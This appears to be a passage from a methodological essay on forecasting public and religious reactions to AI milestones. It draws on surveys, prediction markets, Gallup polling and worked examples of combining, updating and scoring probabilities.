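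Forecasters can still distinguish a dated prediction from the beliefs around it. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the flood prediction but went on believing in messages from aliens. If an AI group's predicted date passes without incident, the best first guess is that its less committed members will leave, and the rest will stop mentioning the date but still expect superintelligence eventually. A group that has little to offer apart from the date will probably dissolve.

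Unlike Martin's prophecy, most forecasts about AI give probabilities. Someone who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2027 has not been refuted if it doesn't arrive by then. To learn how a group with a firm date responds, researchers should record its membership, beliefs and recruitment for several months before the date and at least a year after it. They should also avoid becoming spiritual authorities within the group.

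### Statements and robot preachers

Established religions have already responded to AI. In January 2025, the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on the difference between artificial and human intelligence. It warns against putting a human-made object in God's place, and says AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can at least appear to speak. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had addressed the Industrial Revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. His message for the Catholic Church's 2026 World Day of Social Communications warned about chatbots that simulate affection.

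The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023. Such statements are already part of the baseline, so another one after the next milestone is very likely. Forecasting a decision that requires people to give something up, such as a church banning AI-written sermons or telling its members to avoid a particular product, would be more informative. Official teaching is also a poor measure of what members think. Most American churchgoers with an opinion favoured IVF in 1978, for example, although the Catholic Church opposed it.

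Some believers already use AI in their religious practice. The New York Times describes apps that let Christians "text with Jesus" and similar "godbots" for Muslims and Hindus. People can use these apps without revering the AI.

Bringing AI into worship could also weaken commitment. *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) found that people considered robot preachers less credible than human ones and that exposure to them reduced commitment. One plausible reason is that a robot has given up nothing for its faith. Religious bodies may therefore find AI more useful for translation and administration than for preaching.

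### Would AI shake people's faith?

The theologian Ted Peters asked about 1,300 people what would happen to religion if scientists confirmed intelligent life on another planet. Most believers said that their own faith would survive, but they were more likely to expect a crisis for other people's religions. Non-religious people were the most likely to expect a religious crisis. The earlier study of alien microbes found a similar gap between how people expected to react themselves and how they expected humanity to react.

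Peters's sample did not represent the public, and the predictions remain untested because there has been no contact with aliens. Believers may underestimate their own doubts, or nonbelievers may not realize how easily a religion can absorb surprising news. Still, the result gives reason to distrust confident claims that AGI will destroy other people's faith, especially when nonbelievers make them.

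A slower effect seems more plausible. Jackson, Yam and colleagues argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) that people turn to religion partly for help with practical problems, such as illness and poverty. If AI and robots seem able to solve these problems, people may feel less need for God. Jackson told Chicago Booth that earlier research had not found a strong effect like this from science in general, but the team thinks people see AI as less bound by the laws of nature.

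Researchers compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3% per decade, while in countries with few robots it hardly changed. The pattern held after adjusting for wealth, population, and access to electricity and mobile phones. Religion also declined by about 3% per decade in American metropolitan areas where robot use grew quickly. But industrial robots are a rough substitute for AI, and places that adopt them may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

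In New Zealand, the team followed 69,021 people for up to 11 years and estimated their exposure to AI from how important programming was in their jobs. People in more exposed jobs had much lower odds of believing in God, but much of this gap probably existed before they took the jobs. Among 5,542 people who answered at least six times, the odds ratio for belief when a person's own exposure rose was only 0.98, where 1 would mean no relationship. In a third setting, an Indonesian food factory, employees who used AI more reported being less religious a week later, even after the analysis adjusted for how religious they had been earlier.

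The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,371 people. Half read about advances in AI, such as ChatGPT, and half read about other scientific findings, such as how photosynthesis works. The AI group scored 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale of religious conviction. However, the researchers measured conviction by asking people whether the reading had strengthened it or made them feel closer to God. The lower score may mean only that reading about AI inspired less religious feeling than reading about the other findings, without anyone losing faith.

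The studies make it plausible that automation has a small, gradual effect on religion, but they are weak evidence that a single AI milestone would change anyone's belief. An ordinary poll could not detect a decline of 3% per decade, or about 0.3% a year, in the year after a milestone. Religion was also already declining in many countries before ChatGPT.

Researchers could look for an early effect of AI on religion in attendance at services. The University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline* reports that across more than 100 countries, people typically stop attending services first, then say that religion matters less to them, and only later stop identifying with a religion. If a decline caused by AI follows this pattern, attendance would fall years before more people say they have no religion.

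## Turning the evidence into probabilities

A forecast that "40% of Americans will support a ban" needs a range whose width depends on how far off similar forecasts have been. Few people have tested forecasts of public attitudes to AI. In one of the best tests, Metaculus asked its users in March 2022 to predict five results of the Sentience Institute's 2021 AIMS survey.

### Five survey results

The Sentience Institute had finished its interviews in December 2021 but had not published the results when Metaculus opened its question about a ban on sentient AI, *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022), on 28 February 2022. The question closed on 13 March. Forecasters therefore had to estimate what 1,232 Americans had already said, rather than predict future events. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat,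 2022) compared their forecasts with the results.

| Question or statement | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI ever be sentient? ("yes") | 38.6% | 27–51% | 34.8% |
| Support a global ban on developing sentient AI | 24.4% | 13–38% | 57.7% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 14.8% | 8–25% | 37.2% |
| AI welfare is one of today's most important social issues | 3.7% | 1.5–6.7% | 30.3% |
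| AI may harm future generations | 65.7% | 53–78% | 69.2% |

Two of the five results fell inside the middle half of the forecast, about as many as one would expect from well-judged ranges. But the other three were far outside it, all on the same side. Metaculus's alternative forecast, which gives more weight to some users' predictions, was slightly less accurate than the plain median on four of the five questions.

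Part of the error arises because the Institute leaves out people with no opinion, who made up 17% of the sample on the ban. Among everyone asked, 48% supported a ban (0.577 × 0.831). A forecaster who assumed that "US adults" included people with no opinion would still have been wrong by a factor of two.

The statement about AI welfare suggests another cause. Hardly anyone would bring up the welfare of robots if asked an open question about society's problems, so 3.7% was a sensible guess about what people care about. But the survey read them a statement and asked whether they agreed. If 15% of people agree with anything, as in the earlier example of agreement bias, then a true figure of 3.7% would appear as

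0.15 + 0.85 × 0.037 = 18%.

That would account for a little over half of the gap. The forecasters seem to have predicted what Americans believed more than how they would answer the survey.

The Institute's own researchers, who had designed the survey, also predicted its results before it began. For each of 77 items, they gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained 53 of the results (69%), but an 80% success rate would have meant about 62. If the errors followed a bell curve, ranges about a quarter wider would have been enough. However, 18 of the 24 misses were underestimates, so the researchers also needed to move their ranges upwards, which corrects errors that are mostly in one direction more efficiently than widening alone.

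### Experts and simple trends

Forecasts of changes over time have not done much better. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments held during the COVID pandemic. Teams of social scientists received several years of monthly data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the main American parties, and racial and gender bias, and predicted each month of the following year. The first tournament had 86 teams. The second began six months later with 120 teams, and teams could update their earlier forecasts.

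On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as assuming that a measure would stay at its historical average or continue its recent trend. They were also no more accurate than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, included people from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. The pandemic made the year unusual, so elaborate theories may have done worse than they would in a normal year, but forecasters of AI milestones are also interested in unusual years.

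Forecasters can therefore reasonably start by assuming that the next poll will look like the last one or continue a clear trend. This assumption would have worked well in four of the six intervals in the Pew and Quinnipiac series on AI but missed the two large jumps. A forecaster could keep "no change" as the most likely result while leaving perhaps a one-in-three chance of a move of ten points or more, though six intervals are too few to justify an exact figure.

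### A protest in Washington and a moving date

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a few predictions about society. In the scenario's late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, many people fear that the next systems will take theirs, and "there is a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC" (passage reproduced by BMann Consulting).

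Late 2026 is not over, so the protest could still happen, but it would have to be much larger than the marches earlier in the year. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that an anti-AI march past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in London drew up to 500 people by the organisers' count. A protest against data centers at Virginia's state capital drew 200, and one at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco drew about three dozen. The protests of July 2026 may have involved far more people, but they took place in 42 states and concerned data centers. As is common with vivid predictions, the scenario seems to have been right that opposition would grow but may have been wrong about its form.

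The prediction about fear of losing work fits Gallup's finding in August 2026 that a record 27% of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete. But nobody can score the prediction, because "many people" is too vague. The scenario also gives no probabilities, and a story with dozens of specific details will almost certainly get some of them wrong, however good its authors' judgement. The scenario's more testable social prediction is that in October 2027, 20% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem after a newspaper reveals that a leading company's AI is out of control.

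Metaculus has also asked when concern about AI will go "mainstream" in the United States. The median answer has kept moving.

| When Metaculus showed it | Median date | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | January 2026 | About 11 months |
| July 2025 | 26 April 2026 | About 9 months |
| November 2025 | 8 December 2026 | About 13 months |

The first two rows come from earlier copies of the Metaculus page, from February and July, and the last comes from Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023). The date moved back by eleven months over a nine-month period.

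This looks like a failure, but a sensible forecast can behave in exactly this way. Suppose that an event has a 6% chance of happening each month, whatever has happened before. The median wait is

ln 0.5 / ln 0.94 ≈ 11 months.

If a year passes without the event, the median wait is still 11 months, so the predicted date moves back by a year. This is correct for events that can come at any time, such as an accident that turns the public against AI, but not for changes that build up gradually, because a forecaster who expects a steady rise should be able to see it in the data. The range matters as well as the median. In February 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from April 2025 to July 2027, so a date in late 2026 should not have been surprising.

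The word "mainstream" also makes the question look easier than it is. More than half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's August 2023 survey, yet Metaculus users were still forecasting the date more than two years later. Their standard must therefore have been stricter than majority concern, and someone who had read only the question's title could easily have made a good forecast of a different event.

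### What a market price refers to

Prediction markets publish probabilities that anyone can look up. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price serves as a probability. In April 2026, the market on *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* stood at 89%. A reader who knew about that month's attacks on Sam Altman's home and an Indianapolis councillor might conclude that traders expected a wave of sabotage.

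The price probably had more to do with an airstrike. The question's creator had originally quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky about being willing to destroy a rogue data center, and said that any attack on an AI data center would count. After traders asked about particular cases, the creator added conditions. Minor vandalism would not count, but a serious attempt that guards stopped would. A cyberattack would count only if it aimed to cause physical damage and at least partly succeeded. A lone attacker would need a realistic chance of damaging the data center's capabilities, so shooting at the building would not be enough.

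In early April, Iranian media reported that a US-Israeli strike had hit the data center at Sharif University in Tehran, which supported Iran's national AI platform. One trader, who had bet 1,000 units of play money on "yes", argued that this satisfied every part of the rule. Another replied that the strike had nothing to do with fear of AI and that counting it would punish people who had understood the question's background. The creator leaned towards seeing the strike as opposition to AI development, "just specifically Iranian AI development", but had not decided. The attack on Altman's home had a motive that fitted the question, but the creator ruled that a Molotov cocktail and a broken door fell short of a serious attack on a data center.

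Let *s* be the chance that the creator eventually counts the Iranian strike, and *a* the chance of another qualifying attack before the deadline. The price should then equal

s + (1 − s)a.

The result is 89% if *s* is 80% and *a* is 45%, and also if *s* is 20% and *a* is 86%. These two cases imply very different amounts of future violence but would produce the same price. With only about 20 traders, the price may also be only a rough average of opinion.

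A market on protests gave a much lower probability. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030?* stood at 20%, with about ten traders. The protest can be anywhere in the world, but at least 100,000 people must be physically present and its main aim must be to oppose AGI. One commenter doubted that a technical issue would draw such a crowd, since crowds that size are hard to draw even over wars, and thought a riot over economic shocks was more likely.

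The requirement about the protest's main aim is probably the hardest to meet, since a march of 150,000 people against data centers might not count. It is also unclear whether 100,000 people protesting in 200 towns on the same day would count as one protest or 200. On the other hand, organisers' statements count as evidence, and organisers often report larger crowds than the police do. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will produce a mass movement could rewrite the question to cover any protest against AI or its infrastructure on a single day, with the crowd counted independently. The probability would be higher and more informative about the movement.

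Even a comparison between two issues can mislead. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* lists a related market on whether AI will rank at least as high as abortion in 2028 on Gallup's list of the country's most important problems. In late 2024, traders gave this a 51% chance. AI could meet that condition without becoming a major political issue, since only 1% of Americans named abortion in September 2026, the same share that named computers or technology.

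### Forecasts of harm and government action

Forecasting public reactions also requires estimating how likely the possible triggers are. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the LEAP panel's forecasts for some of these triggers, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. The panel most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

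The dates matter more than the totals for a forecast about the next few years. Assuming that the event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the median expert, this implies roughly

0.62 × 0.25 = 16% by 2031, and 0.62 × 0.50 = 31% by 2035.

Medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly, so these are approximations. The two ways of meeting the threshold could produce very different reactions. A crash that killed 50 people would lead the news for weeks, while $100 billion in losses spread across thousands of companies might look like an ordinary bad year for computer security. The public thinks such an event is much less likely than the experts do, so it might be more shocked if one happened.

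The panel's median expert also gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one thought that such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after it is on sale.

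A forecast can remain unresolved even when what its author cared about has largely happened. For example, on 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this did not count toward resolving the forecast because both models were already out. The suspension is still important evidence about whether governments are becoming willing to intervene.

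LEAP's forecasts of much larger disasters also include predictions about how society would respond. Some forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. Using their low estimates as evidence that the public has little to react to would be circular, because those estimates already assume a strong reaction.

### Will one in ten Americans name AI?

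The rest of the method is easiest to show by forecasting whether at least 10% of American adults will name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll by the end of 2028.

The category closest to AI in responses to Gallup's open-ended question is "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* and Gallup (2026) give the following readings for it and for two much more prominent issues.

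| 2026 | Computers/technology | War in the Middle East | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Under 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| February | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | 20% |
| March | Under 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| April | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| May | Under 0.5% | 5% | 8% |
| June | Under 0.5% | 4% | 9% |
| July | Under 0.5% | 3% | 12% |
| August | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| September | 1% | 7% | 10% |

Gallup's technology category also stood at 1% in December 2025. In a sample of 1,200, 1% is about 12 people and 0.4% is about five, so the rise since July could easily be chance, and reading it as a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in would be a mistake.

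A threshold of 2% would be too low, because a few extra answers could meet it. At 10%, AI would match immigration's share in September and exceed the highest reading for the war in the Middle East, which involved American forces and raised petrol prices. That threshold is high, but an issue can cross it within weeks. People react more strongly to an attack at home than to a war abroad. In October 2001, the share naming terrorism rose from almost nothing to 46%, and the share naming any economic problem fell from 39% to 20%.

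The choice of poll matters as much as the threshold. In October 2026, 44% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote, and 61% said they disliked political leaders who supported building data centers nearby. Both figures are already far above a 10% threshold.

The resolution criteria need a few more rules. Gallup's published whole number counts, so an unrounded 9.5% would normally be enough. Gallup's sorting of the answers is final, because nobody outside Gallup can recode them. If Gallup adds a separate category for AI, a similar Manifold market has a reasonable rule, which is to add the two categories if no respondent appears in both and otherwise use the larger one. Adding them without checking could count people twice, because respondents can name more than one problem, and the answers in July added up to 133%. In April, for example, 8% named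 the war in the Middle East and 5% named war in general, but some people may have named both.

A poll can also show a rise by chance. Given Gallup's margin of error, if the true share stayed at 8% for a year, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one of the 12 monthly polls showed 10%. One such poll is enough for a forecast of a brief scare, but it would be better to require two in a row for a forecast of a lasting change.

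### A much higher estimate

Metaculus users have forecast almost the same measure. In *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), 136 forecasters estimated as of October 2025 that 19.3% of Americans would name the category in January 2028. A list of Metaculus questions that month showed the forecast as 20%, with a range of 9% to 37%. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, as it usually does on the site, the forecasters saw about a three-in-four chance of a reading above 9%.

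To get from 1% in September 2026 to 19.3% in January 2028, the share would have to double about every four months. To reach 10% by the end of 2028, it would have to double about every eight months. Neither is impossible, since salience often jumps rather than growing smoothly, but no such rise had begun by September. The readings after Metaculus's estimate covered a period that included two break-ins by AI agents, the release of Astra and a national argument over data centers, yet the category never rose above 1%.

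The AIMS comparison doesn't show which way to adjust the estimate. Metaculus users underestimated how many people would agree with statements about AI, but they may well overestimate how many will bring up AI unprompted. People who visit a forecasting site to think about AI probably have unusual ideas about what comes to other people's minds. But they may have correctly foreseen that AI will affect many more jobs by 2028 than it had by 2026. A forecaster who gives a much lower probability should at least be able to explain what those 136 people got wrong.

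### Combining the probabilities

All the probabilities in this example are illustrations of the method. Take as the milestone a written statement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, before 1 July 2028, that a system it has released is AGI, under the rules set out earlier. Let its probability be 50%. Suppose that AI reaches 10% in a Gallup poll with probability 35% if a company makes the statement and 15% if none does. Then the overall probability is

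0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.25.

Each number should have reasons behind it that someone else could dispute. The 15%, for instance, could come from two routes. Say there is an 8% chance of a major AI disaster by the end of 2028, about half of LEAP's implied figure for 2031, and a 60% chance that such a disaster would push AI past the threshold. If there is no disaster, say that layoffs, elections or data centers have an 11% chance of doing so. Together these give

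0.08 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.11 = 0.15.

Someone who expects AI to soon cause mass unemployment can now object to the 11%, which is more useful than arguing about whether 25% feels too low.

As in the first worked example, the milestone may not be the cause of the 20-point gap. The same numbers could arise even if the company's statement had no effect.

Imagine that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, there is a 75% chance that a company declares AGI and a 45% chance that AI reaches 10% in Gallup's poll, mostly because many people lose work. If it is slow, the chances are 25% and 5%. Within each of these worlds, the declaration makes no difference to the poll. Since fast and slow progress are equally likely, a declaration means a 75% chance that progress is fast, and the absence of one means a 25% chance. The probability of the reaction after a declaration is then

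0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.35,

and without one it is

0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.15.

An AGI declaration is correlated with public alarm because the same conditions tend to produce both, much as rain brings out umbrellas and wets the streets. Timing can make this correlation an even worse guide to the declaration's effect. If a poll reached 10% in 2027 and a company declared AGI in 2028, the forecast would count the reaction as accompanying the milestone, even though the reaction came first.

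This matters for some decisions but not others. A charity deciding how many counsellors to hire needs only the 35%, because it is planning for conditions after a declaration. A company deciding whether to make the declaration needs to know its effect, and the 20-point gap could badly mislead it. The same caution applies to LEAP's conditional forecasts. The median expert gave a 5% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress by 2030 is rapid, and 1% if it is slow, but the Forecasting Research Institute says such comparisons only partly identify the risk that rapid progress adds.

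To estimate the declaration's effect on the reaction, a forecaster would hold constant whatever causes both. For example, they could ask for the probability of the reaction given a declaration and an unemployment rate below 5%, then ask again with the same unemployment condition but no declaration. If the difference between the two probabilities fell from 20 points to three once unemployment was held constant, most of the original difference would have come from the economy. Daily polling around the announcement would provide better evidence, but only after the fact.

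### Updating on a new poll

Suppose that in spring 2027 Gallup reports 4% for AI, and the forecaster thinks that a reading this high by then is three times as likely if AI will reach 10% by the end of 2028 as if it won't. Say the chances are 60% and 20%. The new probability is

(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 50%.

The calculation is easier with odds. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying those odds by three gives 3 to 3, or 50%.

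The hard part is choosing the likelihood ratio, the "three", which compares how probable the reading is if the prediction is right with how probable it is if the prediction is wrong. Many people consider only the first probability, but a high reading would also occur in some futures where interest in AI peaks at 5% and fades. A reading that is equally likely either way should not change the forecast, however dramatic the news coverage.

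Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. If YouGov reports a similar rise in the same week, both polls probably reflect the same news story. Multiplying the odds by three again would raise the probability from 50% to 75%, when the second poll might justify only a small increase. A new rise three months later, after the story had faded, would deserve more weight.

A forecaster who would raise the probability after a 4% reading must lower it if that reading does not come. By the same assumptions, the probability would fall to

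(0.25 × 0.40) / (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.80) = 14%.

Before the spring there is a 30% chance that the forecast will move to 50% and a 70% chance that it will move to 14%, which averages out to the original 25%. If a forecaster expects next year's evidence to raise the probability on average, they should raise it now.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The original forecast of 25% would score

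(1 − 0.25)² = 0.56 if AI reaches 10%, and (0 − 0.25)² = 0.06 if it does not.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25 every time. A 25% forecast would score 0.56 if the event happened, but that would not show the forecast was wrong, since events with a 25% chance should happen one time in four. Someone who said 75%, close to what Metaculus's range implies, would score 0.06 if the event happened and 0.56 if it did not. Either outcome would give one forecaster a better score without showing which had reasoned better.

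Judging whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts. If a forecaster says 25% on 40 unrelated questions, about 10 of the events should happen, but anything from 5 to 15 is compatible with good judgement. Forty questions about reactions to AI would be related, because one disaster could cause a dozen of the events together. The forecasts should therefore cover different countries, periods and kinds of reaction, including routine ones such as whether a poll will stay within two points of its last reading.

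The forecaster should record the parts of the forecast separately. At 50%, the prediction about the milestone scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone occurs, so the score doesn't measure skill. If no company declares AGI in time, only the 15% can be scored, not the 35%. A forecast that moved from 25% to 50% in spring 2027 and stayed there should be scored over the whole period, including its updates, because scoring only the final number would reward people who waited until the answer was obvious.

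### When to revise

A forecaster should write down in advance what would change the forecast, because it is easy to explain away an inconvenient poll once it has arrived. For the Gallup example, the list might look like this:

- Gallup reports 3% or more for two months in a row. On a sample of 1,200, chance is very unlikely to produce this if the true share is still 1%.
- Gallup begins to report AI separately, or changes how it sorts answers about jobs and data centers. The forecast may need a new probability even if opinion has not moved.
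- An AI system causes many deaths, or a large employer dismisses much of its staff and credits AI. The forecaster should not wait for the next monthly poll, which may arrive after the reaction has peaked.
- A war, recession or other crisis takes over the list, leaving less room for AI.
- A company declares AGI. The probability should move towards 35%, but not automatically all the way. That figure is an average over early and late declarations, and one in late June 2028, with AI still at 1%, would leave only about six polls in which to reach 10%.
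- Two people who agree about the facts disagree about whether the event has happened. They should settle the rule before anyone updates the number.
- Nothing happens. If the chance of reaching the threshold is spread evenly over the 27 months from September 2026, a forecast of 25% should fall to about 15% after a quiet year. A forecast that still stands at 25% in September 2027 needs a new reason.
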